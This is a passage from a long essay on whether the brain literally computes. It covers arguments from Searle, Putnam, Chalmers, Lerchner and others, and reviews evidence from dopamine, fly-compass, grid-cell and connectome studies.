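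Others say that the brain programs itself when it learns. Brette answers that learning follows particular biological processes and cannot produce just any program. A cat cannot program itself to play chess. Someone who could rewire the cat's neurons at will might get it to play, but then that person would be the programmer.

The argument about learning leads to Brette's most technical objection. In McCulloch and Pitts's model, the activity of the units changes while the network runs, but the connections stay as the modeller set them, so they serve as the program. In a brain, the strengths of the connections, or synaptic weights, also change all the time, through the same kind of biological process as everything else. Brette therefore argues that the modeller's distinction between settings fixed from outside and the activity that follows from them doesn't exist in the brain.

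This last point is weaker than the others, because a computer does not need such a line either. Turing's universal machine stores the description it follows on the same tape as its calculations, and many programs change their own data, or even their own instructions, as they run. Brette also counts backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting the weights of an artificial network, as an algorithm. So changing weights are compatible with an algorithm if the changes follow one. The objection does refute the idea that synaptic weights are a program that somebody has loaded into the brain.

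Brette's position on people has also shifted. *Brains as Computers* allowed that people who follow written instructions might be computers in a trivial sense, but in the 2026 excerpt Brette writes that neither a brain nor a person can literally be a computer, because they are not programmable. The earlier view seems right. Anyone who can read the table for adding one can follow it, and can then follow a different table, like the clerk Turing started from.

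### The adding machine's reply

The best reply to Brette's argument about programming is that a machine can run an algorithm without being programmable. Pascal's adding machine runs an algorithm for addition, and no user can instruct it to do anything else. If the brain is like this machine, the question of who programs it does not arise. The brain could have evolved to run an algorithm without a programmer, just as the eye's lens evolved to focus light without a designer.

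Brette partly anticipates this reply, observing that most debates concern whether the brain computes, not whether it is a computer. But a defender who uses the reply can no longer argue that the brain differs from a fountain or a telegraph because it is universal, since an adding machine computes without being universal. The difference must then be that the brain carries out definite procedures, which other materials could carry out equally well.

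Brette doubts that the brain runs an algorithm. In a blog post, Brette compares a row of dominoes with a tent. Both respond to a push according to the laws of physics. The dominoes fall in separate steps, which one might describe as an algorithm, but the tent just sways until its parts balance. Similarly, a box of gas with a heater and a pressure gauge gives the correct answer to a multiplication because the pressure equals the temperature multiplied by a constant, yet the box goes through no steps of multiplying. The Phillips machine is a larger example. So a system that turns inputs into the right outputs does not necessarily run an algorithm. Brette thinks the brain, with its neurons interacting in continuous time, is more like the tent.

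However, a system with continuous physics can still carry out an algorithm. The voltage in a transistor varies continuously, and Pascal's wheels pass through every position between 3 and 4. These devices work in steps because their builders made sure that small differences within a step don't affect the result. A nerve impulse is somewhat similar, since it is nearly the same size whatever triggers it. But the timing of impulses can vary by any amount and may affect what other neurons do. To show that the brain is more like an adding machine than a tent, defenders of the computational view have to find its steps and explain why describing it in steps is more than a convenience.

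## Whether computation is a fact about a physical system

A scientist who identifies computational steps in the brain still has to show that they belong to the brain and not just to the description. John Searle argued in 1990 that nobody can show this for the brain or any other object. If he was right, "the brain computes" could never be a discovery in the way "the heart pumps blood" was, and describing the brain as a computer would be no more justified than describing it as a fountain was.

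### Searle's wall

Searle starts from the fact that computers can be made of almost anything. People have proposed making them out of pigeons, or out of cats, mice and cheese, because a computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. A carburettor can also be made of different materials, but only ones that can produce a particular physical effect.

Searle says that by that standard, everything is a computer. He argues that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements matches the steps of the word processor WordStar. A big enough wall would run every program, including any program the brain runs.

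Searle's second claim, which he considers more important, is that being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical feature like mass, so someone has to assign these symbols. He compares computers to chairs. People might find a natural object shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for someone who uses it or regards it as one. He therefore says the statement that the brain is a digital computer "does not get up to the level of falsehood", because it has no clear meaning.

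Searle makes an exception for people who consciously follow rules. Someone doing long division follows the steps deliberately, and the rules explain what that person does, so Turing's clerk really does compute. Searle rejects the claim that the brain computes unconsciously, for example when it judges how far away something is. He thinks the brain no more computes that distance than a nail computes how far to go into the wood. This argument is about whether a physical process can be a computation at all, whereas his Chinese room argument is about meaning.

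### Putnam's rock

Searle did not explain how to match a wall to a program, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a method two years earlier, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality*. Putnam was attacking computational functionalism, the theory that the functions defining mental states are computations. He had introduced the theory himself in the 1960s.

Putnam's example is an automaton that only alternates between two states, A and B. He matches it to an ordinary object, such as a rock, over seven minutes, but four are enough to show the method. Light and gravity from outside keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄ each stand for all the states the rock passes through in the first, second, third and fourth minutes. Putnam puts *s*₁ and *s*₃ into one group, *a*, and *s*₂ and *s*₄ into another,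 *b*.

| Minute starting at | State of the rock | Group | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *s*₁ | *a* | A |
| 12:01 | *s*₂ | *b* | B |
| 12:02 | *s*₃ | *a* | A |
| 12:03 | *s*₄ | *b* | B |

The rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B. The same method works for any sequence of states, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary object implements every automaton of this kind. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, a rock would have a mind.

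The method looks like cheating because *s*₁ and *s*₃ have nothing in common except that the automaton is in state A during those minutes. Whoever draws up the table must already know what the automaton does, so nobody could use the rock to find out. But this complaint is hard to turn into an objection, because that would require an objective test of which groups of states are natural. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, thinks no such test is available and looks for the mistake elsewhere.

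### Why the rock fails

Chalmers argues that to implement an automaton, an object must be such that it would follow the automaton's rules in situations that did not arise as well as in those that did. For every rule, it must be true that if the object were in the matching physical state, this would cause it to enter the right next state. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock might have entered a state that is not in the table. And if the automaton has rules that it did not use in those four minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

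Chalmers then shows that a rock with a clock and a dial would pass this test. A clock is a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the sequence reliable, and each new setting of the dial provides another series of states to match with the unused rules. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because once started, each can only follow a fixed sequence of states.

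An automaton with input is harder to match. Suppose it switches between A and B only when someone presses a button, and someone presses it at 12:01, 12:02 and 12:03. The automaton again goes through A, B, A, B, and the rock matches it as before. But if nobody had pressed the button at 12:02, the automaton would have stayed in B, while the rock's clock would still have moved on to *s*₃, which the table counts as A. The rock matched the automaton only because someone happened to press the button at those three times.

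An object that keeps a record of every input can pass even this test. It is in a different state after every possible series of inputs, so someone can draw up a table that correctly matches each of its states to a state of the automaton. In Chalmers's example, one automaton always outputs 0, and another checks whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 regardless. By this test, a simple device that always outputs 0 would implement both if it also had a dial and a record of its inputs.

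Chalmers therefore adds that an implementation must have parts that match the parts of the computation. For example, if someone turns the tens wheel of Pascal's adding machine from 3 to 7, a carry from the units wheel must still push it forward by one, to 8. The rock has no separate parts that affect one another like this. A fake could still meet the requirement, but only if each part recorded the state of every other part at every step. A fake with three parts would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps.

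Chalmers admits that his definition is imperfect, because such a fake is at least logically possible. The definition may also exclude too much, because it requires a separate physical region for each part, and ordinary computers move data around in memory. Still, it excludes rocks, and almost certainly Searle's wall.

Searle expected this kind of reply. He wrote that a tighter definition could probably avoid the result that everything is a computer, but that someone would still have to assign the 0s and 1s. Chalmers has therefore answered the argument about the wall but not the one about the chair. But Searle also concedes that scientists might discover a pattern of events in the brain that matches a program. If that pattern includes what would happen with other inputs, defenders of the computational view would have most of what they want to find.

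Searle objects that a pattern has no causal power of its own and so explains nothing. An error in the adding machine seems to be a counterexample. If the units wheel fails to carry, the machine adds 27 and 13 and gets 30 instead of 40. The missing carry explains this error, and the explanation would be the same if the wheels were wooden.

Bishop (2002) replied to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count* with a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argued only that every such object goes through the same states as a given automaton on one particular run. This does not threaten the claim that thinking is computation. As Chalmers points out, a videotape of someone's life also goes through the right sequence, and nobody supposes that it thinks, because it could not respond to anything new.

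The weaker claim may matter more for consciousness. If part of a person's brain is inactive while they look at something red, disconnecting that part would change what the brain would do in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that this would change the experience of red. Chalmers credits the philosopher Tim Maudlin with this problem and leaves it open.

### One gate, two functions

A physical system can satisfy Chalmers's conditions for more than one computation. The gate below outputs a high voltage, 5 volts, only when both inputs are high.

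| Inputs | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The gate computes AND in the third column and OR in the fourth. Both readings are correct for every possible input, so considering what the gate would have done with other inputs doesn't settle which function it computes. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) use this gate in *From Maps to Metabolism* to argue that what a device computes always depends partly on an observer.

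The observer's freedom is limited, though. Nobody can make this gate compute "one or the other but not both", even by labelling each wire separately, because that function gives each answer in two of the four cases, while this gate gives one output in three cases and the other in one. Bishop and Nasuto themselves note that more complex circuits have fewer consistent readings.

A gate's connections can also help settle which function it computes. Suppose each of a gate's two inputs goes high when someone turns a key, and a high output opens a vault. The vault opens only if both people turn their keys, so the gate computes AND. Suppose that in another building, each input of an identical gate goes low when a detector senses smoke, and a low output sounds a siren. The siren sounds if either detector senses smoke, so this gate computes OR.

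Philosophers disagree about why the connections matter. Oron Shagrir thinks that what a device computes depends on what its states represent, for example smoke. Frances Egan replies, in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, that the relevant facts about the surroundings concern causes, not representation. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* also proposes to settle such cases without representation.

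An observer can still call the smoke alarm an AND device, because it stays silent only if both rooms are free of smoke. But this is the same fact in different words, so anyone who accepts either description will predict the same behaviour. The gate shows that the names "AND" and "OR" are partly a matter of convention, but not that its behaviour is. A brain is already connected to eyes and muscles, so it does not need a reader to connect its signals to anything.

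### Which things compute?

In Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism that has the function of processing states according to rules that do not depend on what the states are made of. *Miscomputing Individualistically* explains that this excludes digestion, which consists of particular chemical changes to particular molecules. The mechanism also determines which states count as the same. If the rest of a circuit reacts the same way to 4.8 volts and 5 volts, both voltages are the same digit, though engineers can choose whether to call it 0 or 1.

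In *Why we view the brain as a computer*, Shagrir (2006) supports computational neuroscience but doubts that anyone can draw this line. He reviews the usual conditions for being a computer, such as having states that represent something and following a mathematical description, and finds that planets, stomachs and washing machines meet them too. He concludes that being a computer is "a matter of perspective".

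In his view, neuroscientists adopt this perspective to explain how the brain performs tasks that involve representing things, such as guiding a hand to a target. Their explanation works if the mathematical relations between the brain's signals match those between the things represented. They can be wrong about whether these relations match, even if calling the brain a computer is a choice.

Chalmers accepts that every object computes something, if only because every object implements a trivial automaton with a single state. Putnam and Searle argued for the much stronger claim that every object computes everything. Only this claim would imply that a rock performs the same computations as a brain.

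On the weaker claim, everything is a computer. Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, warns that such a theory risks meaning nothing unless its supporters can say what a thing would have to be like not to be a computer. The claim also would not answer the historical objection, because fountains and telegraphs would compute too. The brain would differ from them in which computations it carries out.

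Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, gives a stricter definition than Shagrir's. Something computes if it contains representations and a mechanism that manipulates them, responding only to the property that does the representing. A digital computer can represent the number 86 as 01010110, with 5 volts for each 1 and no voltage for each 0. An analog computer can represent it as 86 volts. Voltage does the representing in both machines, so changing the voltages in the right way is computing, but heating the circuit or painting it red is not.

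Maley applies this to the noctuid moth, which bats hunt. The louder a bat's calls, the faster a nerve in the moth's ear fires. The moth turns away from the sound when the firing is slow, and flies erratically or closes its wings and drops when it is fast enough. Maley concludes that the firing rate represents how close the bat is, and that the moth's neurons compute with it. He classes this as analog computation because the rate itself rises and falls with the loudness, and he thinks the brain is probably an analog computer.

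Maley means his claim literally, and evidence that brains have no representations, or do not manipulate them in the right way, could refute it. But his definition depends on what counts as a representation, and he admits that neuroscientists use the word loosely. A thermostat might count as a computer too, since the bend of its metal strip represents the temperature and switches the heating on and off.

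A more important difficulty is that analog computation need not proceed in definite steps. If the whole brain works like the moth's ear, it may literally compute without running an algorithm, and Romain Brette's comparison of the brain to a swaying tent would be partly right. Someone who says the brain computes therefore needs to say whether they are counting analog computation.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

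In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, revives Searle's second claim to argue that no AI can become conscious by running a program. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that he does not speak for the company.

Lerchner accepts that a physical system can settle into stable states without help, as a transistor does when it holds at 5 volts. But he thinks only a conscious being, whom he calls a mapmaker, can turn such states into symbols from a fixed list. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, and he thinks it leaves the computation unchanged only because a mapmaker has decided to count both voltages as the same symbol.

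Lerchner imagines a device that steps through a series of voltages. The series is a melody under one key to the symbols, the same melody played backwards under a second, and a stream of share prices under a third. Nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings. He infers that there is no computation without a mapmaker to supply the key, and therefore that consciousness has to come before computation and cannot result from it. He allows that a machine could be conscious because of its physical material and how that material behaves.

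Ma and Kanai (2026) published a detailed reply, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, in June. They agree that labels such as "melody" and "share prices" depend on an observer. But they argue that a mechanism could go through many series of voltages, and that the whole set has a structure that labels do not affect. A claim about which states a device treats alike can be wrong, because it predicts what will happen when someone interferes with the device, whereas relabelling the states changes no prediction.

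An engineer can test Lerchner's own example by raising the voltage from 2.0 to 2.1. If the next transistor does not react, the circuit itself treats the two voltages as equivalent. Somebody designed it that way, but it will keep working that way when nobody is there to interpret it.

Ma and Kanai give the example of a Hopfield network, a set of connected units that settles into one of several stored patterns. It returns to the same pattern after a slight disturbance but settles into another after a large enough one. A lookup table could produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but it would not recover from disturbances in this way, and this difference does not depend on how anyone labels the states.

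Ma and Kanai concede that scientists still have to decide where a system ends, which variables to measure and how to intervene, and that these choices depend on theory as well as on the system. They also concede that they have not shown that consciousness depends on this kind of organisation. They have shown only that a computation can be more than a label, which is enough to block Lerchner's argument but not to prove that any computation is conscious.

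### Bishop and Nasuto on mechanisms

Bishop and Nasuto extend Lerchner's argument to mechanistic accounts such as Piccinini's. They say that two different devices carrying out the same computation share only an abstract type, and that someone has to decide which devices belong to it. Requiring the right mechanism narrows the type but doesn't make it any less abstract.

This argument would also imply that pumping is not a fact about a physical system, since hearts and bicycle pumps also share only an abstract type. But they pump whether or not anyone classifies them, and Searle himself uses the pumping of the heart as an example of a plain fact.

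Bishop and Nasuto have a better argument against the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, who holds that if a mechanism evolved by natural selection because of what it does, it has a function without needing a designer or an interpreter. They accept that this rules out many descriptions, but reply that the same mechanism will still fit several incompatible computations, as the gate fits both AND and OR.

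The gate, however, is a poor model for this, because its two descriptions are translations of each other. If two descriptions of a brain circuit predict different effects of an intervention, researchers can decide between them by experiment. If not, both may be true, just as a heart is both a pump and a gland that releases hormones.

Bishop and Nasuto themselves think consciousness depends on metabolism, the chemistry by which a living thing maintains itself. They cite a robot that Nasuto and colleagues controlled with rat neurons grown in a dish. The robot showed no sign of understanding, and they take this to show that living tissue isn't enough without a whole organism to maintain it. But few people would expect a small culture of neurons to understand anything, whatever theory they hold, so the robot is weak evidence for Bishop and Nasuto's view.

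They also repeat Bishop's older argument that if running the right program were enough for consciousness, and every object ran every program, then rocks and clouds would be conscious. The argument depends on Putnam's result or Bishop's weaker version of it, so it fails if a system implements a program only when it would also have followed that program in different circumstances.

### What follows for thinking

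Most of this recent debate is about consciousness, so it shouldn't count as evidence against the claim that thinking is computation. Bishop and Nasuto say they are arguing against the idea that a machine could become conscious by computing, and they accept that mechanistic accounts have had real success in explaining cognition. But they also write that computation "does not happen in nature", which, if true, would apply to thinking as well. They support this claim with the arguments about abstract types and the gate.

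Lerchner separately claims that people think by combining concepts they have drawn from experience. Someone who has seen red things and whales can imagine a flying red whale, whereas an AI has only empty symbols to combine. But he also says that AI simulates the rules for combining concepts "flawlessly". If so, there are rules, and a machine can follow them well enough to choose a chess move or recognise a face. In his view, the machine lacks experience. That leaves open whether the brain follows such rules, as the computational view of mind claims.

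Lerchner also has to explain how a brain can have concepts without a second mapmaker inside it to read its signals. He answers that a living body sorts its surroundings into distinct states through its own metabolism, with nobody choosing or reading them. But if a body can do this, a brain that computes needs no outside mapmaker either. Its own reactions determine which of its signals count as the same, and experimenters can find out which ones do by changing a signal and recording how the next neurons respond.

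## Brain circuits that computational theories predicted

A successful prediction is strong evidence for a theory only if it would probably have failed had the theory been false. Hodgkin and Huxley made a prediction of this kind when they calculated the speed of the squid's nerve impulse, but they did not need to claim that the axon computes anything. Other researchers have made such predictions from theories about what brain circuits compute.

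A correct prediction may show only that a circuit has a good mathematical model, as a planet's orbit does. One test of whether it shows more is whether the prediction still follows without the claim that the circuit computes something.

### Dopamine and surprise

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons deep in the brain use to signal to many other regions. Starting in the 1980s, the physiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys. When a monkey unexpectedly got a drop of fruit juice, the neurons fired a short burst. Schultz then trained monkeys to touch a lever when a light came on, and rewarded them with juice. After several days, the neurons fired at the light and no longer reacted to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired well below their normal rate just when the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

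Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explained these recordings with a formula from artificial intelligence. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced the learning procedure behind it, temporal difference learning, in the early 1980s. A learner estimates the value of each moment, meaning the total reward it expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. It could wait until all the rewards had arrived and then correct its estimates, but it would have to remember every one of them. Instead, it compares its estimates for two successive moments:

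δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*V*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

The prediction error δ is the reward *r* at the present moment, plus the value of the next moment multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, minus the value of the present moment. When the error is positive, things are going better than expected, and the learner raises its estimate.

Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, so γ is 1.

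| Event | Reward | Value of next moment | Value of present moment | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before learning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Light, after learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Juice, after learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No juice, after learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The value just before the light is 0 because the monkey cannot tell when the light will come on. The errors match the recordings, with a burst for +1, no change for 0 and a dip for −1. Schultz and colleagues report that between 55 and 80 percent of dopamine neurons respond this way.

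This first match was not a forecast, because Sutton and Barto had based their procedure on how animals learn, and Montague (1996) had already applied it to Schultz's recordings. But Sutton and Barto had not designed the procedure with dopamine in mind, and it led to predictions that experimenters could later test.

One of these predictions was that the dopamine burst would move from the juice to the light in small steps. On the first trial, the learner raises the value of the moment just before the juice. On later trials, the error therefore appears when that moment begins, then one moment earlier, and so on back to the light. For years, most experimenters saw only a shrinking response to the reward and a growing response to the cue. In 2022, Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues measured dopamine activity in mice and found the gradual backward shift.

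Another prediction concerned blocking. If a rat has learned that a light means food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, although food follows it every time. According to the formula, this happens because the light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. In 2001 Schultz's group found that dopamine neurons hardly respond to such an added cue. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues created an artificial error by making rats' dopamine neurons fire just as the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the added cue.

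The simplest version of the theory also made a wrong prediction. If the juice comes half a second early, the formula implies a burst, followed by a dip when no juice comes at the usual time. Schultz's group saw the burst but no dip. Modellers later fixed this by assuming that an animal stops waiting once it has had its juice. That is plausible, but the theory's predictions then depend heavily on assumptions about how the brain keeps time, and Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about this.

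Defenders of the computational view also need to find the steps of the computation. In 2015 Neir Eshel and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons subtract the expected reward or divide by it. They gave mice drops of different sizes, some after a cue and some without warning. Division would reduce large responses more than small ones, while subtraction would reduce each by the same amount. The results fitted subtraction, which the researchers traced partly to neighbouring neurons that inhibit the dopamine neurons when the animal expects a reward. But in 2016 Ju Tian and colleagues recorded other neurons that feed into the dopamine system and found that many carry mixed information about reward and expectation. The brain seems to do the subtraction without a separate stage for each term of the formula.

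The computational approach contributed more here than a convenient description. The idea of subtraction came from asking how any learner, whatever it is made of, should correct its expectations, and nothing in the physiology had suggested it. A critic could restate the explanation without the word "computation", by saying that dopamine strengthens recently active connections and that certain cells inhibit its release. That account would predict the same results if it kept the subtraction.

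Computational theories have continued to predict how dopamine neurons behave. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Harvard borrowed an idea from AI programs that learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average. They found that the same size of reward made some of a mouse's dopamine neurons signal "better than expected" and others "worse", as if some neurons used higher predictions than others. In 2025 Paul Masset and colleagues reported that different dopamine neurons also discount the future at different rates, as if each had its own discount factor, γ.

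### A rival formula

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong, Taylor and colleagues argued that dopamine does not signal a prediction error. In their theory, an animal that gets a reward looks back for its likely cause. Suppose a bell rings ten times and food follows every time, but food also comes ten times without the bell. The bell predicts food with certainty, but an animal looking back would find that the bell came before only half of the food. Jeong and colleagues gave mice drops of sugar water at random times and found that the dopamine response to the drops grew with experience. A prediction error should not grow here, because experience could only make the mice expect the drops more.

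Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested the two theories against each other. They trained mice to associate an odour with a reward, then gave them extra rewards, which came without warning for some mice and after a second odour for others. Under the backward-looking theory, both kinds of extra reward should weaken the response to the first odour, because it now comes before a smaller share of the rewards. But the mice's licking and their dopamine response to the first odour fell only when the extra rewards came without warning. Prediction-error models can reproduce this result if they represent the time between trials properly.

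*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, published in January 2026, argues that this conclusion is premature. When two odours lead to the same reward, mice may come to treat them as one. Every reward would then still follow what the mice treat as the same odour, so they would keep associating the first odour with the reward even if they learn by looking back from rewards.

The next month, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) reported a result that is harder for the standard theory to explain, in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They taught two groups of 19 mice that a tone meant sugar water. One group waited 60 seconds between trials, and the other 600. The first group needed an average of 94 trials to learn and the second only 8.8. The waits alone add up to 94 minutes for the first group and 88 for the second, so learning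 took nearly the same time with about a tenth as many trials. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the second group. A modeller can choose a learning rate to fit each group, but the prediction-error formula doesn't explain why the rate should be ten times higher when the waits are ten times longer.

Researchers also disagree about what dopamine does once neurons release it. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), experimenters triggered dopamine bursts in rats. The rats linked cues with the events that followed, but the cues did not gain value of their own, although the simple formula requires that they do. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (March 2026) accepts that prediction errors describe dopamine responses well, but finds that mice's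 licking follows the dopamine signal more closely than it follows the estimated value. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024), Balsam, Simpson and colleagues propose that animals' learning depends on how much information a cue gives about when the reward will come.

The main rival theories in this dispute are all about what the brain calculates. Each formula implies results that the others do not, so experiments can count against a particular formula. They do not test the computational view as a whole, because if they rule out the prediction error, neuroscientists will probably replace it with another formula.

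### The fly's compass

Rats have head-direction cells, each of which fires when the animal faces a particular way, even in the dark. In the mid-1990s William Skaggs and colleagues, and separately Kechen Zhang, proposed a circuit that could produce this firing. They imagined the cells arranged in a ring by preferred direction, with each cell exciting its neighbours and inhibiting cells further away. Activity then gathers into a single bump, which can rest anywhere on the ring, and its position shows which way the animal is facing.

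The bump also has to move when the animal turns. Skaggs and colleagues added cells that are active during left or right turns and connect back to the ring slightly to one side, so they push the bump one way during a left turn and the other way during a right turn. The ring was only a way of drawing the connections, since nobody expected the cells to lie in a circle.

In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman imaged the brains of fruit flies walking on a ball and saw a bump of activity move around a doughnut-shaped structure as the flies turned. Halassa, in *Is the Brain a Computer?*, describes how the bump stays in place in the dark and jumps to the right position when landmarks reappear. In 2017, Jayaraman's group used light to create a second bump, and the first one vanished, as expected if the cells inhibit one another. That year, two groups also identified the cells that move the bump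 around the ring, and their connections are shifted to one side, as in the model.

The pattern of excitation and inhibition can explain a single, lasting bump without the claim that the circuit computes, just as poles and ropes explain the resting shape of Romain Brette's tent. But theorists added the sideways connections because of the job the circuit has to do, since without them the bump would stop matching the fly's direction.

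A later study of flies used this kind of reasoning more precisely. In a crosswind, a fly may face one way and travel another, so it has to work out its direction of travel. In 2022 Cheng Lyu, Larry Abbott and Gaby Maimon showed how its brain does this with waves of activity across a row of neurons. The position of a wave's peak stands for a direction, and its height for a length, so each wave works like an arrow. When neurons add two equal waves with peaks at 0° and 90°, the result is a single wave with its peak halfway between:

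cos θ + cos(θ − 90°) = √2 cos(θ − 45°)

Two equal arrows pointing at 0° and 90° also add up to an arrow at 45°, √2 times as long as either one. The fly adds four waves, one for each of the directions 45° and 135° to the left and right of where it is facing. Its estimate is right only if the connections put every wave's peak in the correct place.

The wiring map showed the shifts that the calculation needs. Halassa concludes that the "synaptic wiring is the computation". Researchers had already published the map in 2020, so the theory did not forecast the result, but the comparison still tested the theory because the map might not have matched it.

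To identify the right shifts, the theorists had to assume that the circuit adds directions correctly. Equations could describe the circuit without mentioning direction, but physics alone could not have identified the right shifts, because a circuit with the wrong ones would obey physical laws just as well. The fly also seems to use the result. When researchers in Maimon's group artificially moved the bump in 2019, flies turned to bring it back.

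However, the compass does not fit the strictest form of the computational view. The bump can move smoothly and the neurons add all four waves at once, so the circuit is more like one of Maley's analog computers than a machine that runs an algorithm.

### Grid cells and the doughnut

In 2005 the laboratory of May-Britt and Edvard Moser in Norway described grid cells in rats. Each grid cell fires when the rat is at any of many places on the floor, which together form a grid of equilateral triangles. The cells belong to groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' patterns have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.

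Because each module's pattern repeats, it takes several modules together to specify a rat's location. For example, if one module repeats every 30 centimetres along a line and another every 40, the combination repeats only every 120. Halassa compares this to overlapping rulers with different tick marks.

Theorists soon extended the ring model to two dimensions. In the new models, cells lie on an imaginary sheet, and a bump of activity moves across it as the rat walks. When the rat has walked one full spacing along any axis of the pattern, the module must return to the activity it started with, so the sheet's opposite edges have to be joined. Joining one pair of edges gives a tube, and joining the ends of the tube gives a doughnut shape, or torus.

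This claim is about the activity of the whole module, not how its cells are arranged in the brain. At each moment, a researcher can list how strongly every cell is firing and treat the list as one point in a space with one dimension per cell. If the models are right, the points collected over time form a torus. Mathematicians recognise a torus by its holes. It is a single piece with two independent loops, one around the tube and one along it, and it encloses one cavity. A sphere also encloses one cavity but has no such loops.

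Richard Gardner and colleagues published the test in 2022. They recorded hundreds of grid cells at once in rats and found that the combined activity of the cells within a single module formed a torus. Positions on the torus corresponded to positions on the floor.

Finding a torus while a rat is exploring is not very surprising, because any group of cells with the same repeating pattern and enough different shifts will produce one, whether or not the cells are connected to one another. Sleep was a riskier test. The torus should break up when the rat is no longer moving or looking around if the pattern comes from outside information, but remain if it comes from connections between the cells. The torus remained, which favoured the network models over rivals in which each cell gets its pattern from its inputs.

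The torus still does not show that grid cells compute a position. In 1952 Turing described how interacting chemicals could produce spots on an animal's skin, a process nobody calls computation. Many grid-cell models form their patterns in a similar way, with cells that inhibit others at a certain distance. The computational claim is that rats use the circuit to track their position by adding up their movements. Mariana Gil and colleagues found some support for this in 2018. Mice with a genetic change that disrupted their grid cells were worse at finding their way back without landmarks. But the change also affected other cells in the same region, so the evidence is weaker than for the fly's compass.

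### Simulating a fly from its wiring

Researchers with a complete wiring map can try to predict what a brain does without first guessing what it computes. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons of an adult fly's brain. The simulated neurons all work the same way. Each adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The researchers set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses. They then activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, noted which others fired, and tested these predictions by switching neurons on or off in live flies.

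About nine in ten of the predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested were correct. This is impressive for such a simple model, but a model that always predicted "no effect" would also often be right, because most neurons in a fly's brain have nothing to do with feeding. The more informative predictions were about which neurons make the fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. Shiu and colleagues didn't need to claim that the brain computes to get these results, since they simulated it much as weather services simulate a storm.

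In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used a hypothesis about computation to fill gaps in the wiring map. They built network models of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. The map showed which cells connect, but not exactly how strong the connections are or how fast each cell type reacts. The researchers trained the networks to detect motion in video clips and estimated the missing values through this training. The activity of the simulated cells then agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies, which the researchers had not used in the training. Networks that were better at detecting motion also tended to match the real cells better.

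This prediction depended on the claim that the circuit computes. If the fly's visual system did not analyse motion, there would be no reason to expect a model trained on motion to reproduce the activity of individual cells.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed in 2025 that such extra information matters because networks with identical wiring can behave very differently if their cells have different properties. In their simulations, recordings from a small sample of the cells were often enough to predict the activity of the rest.

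### A microchip and a lobster's stomach

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on something that is certainly a computer, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Some removals stopped only one of the games. The transistors involved are parts of general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that this game happened to need, so it would be a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of a pixel on the screen, but this correlation does little to explain what those transistors do. When they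 searched for overall patterns, they mostly found things like the chip's clock signal. None of their methods revealed how the chip processes information.

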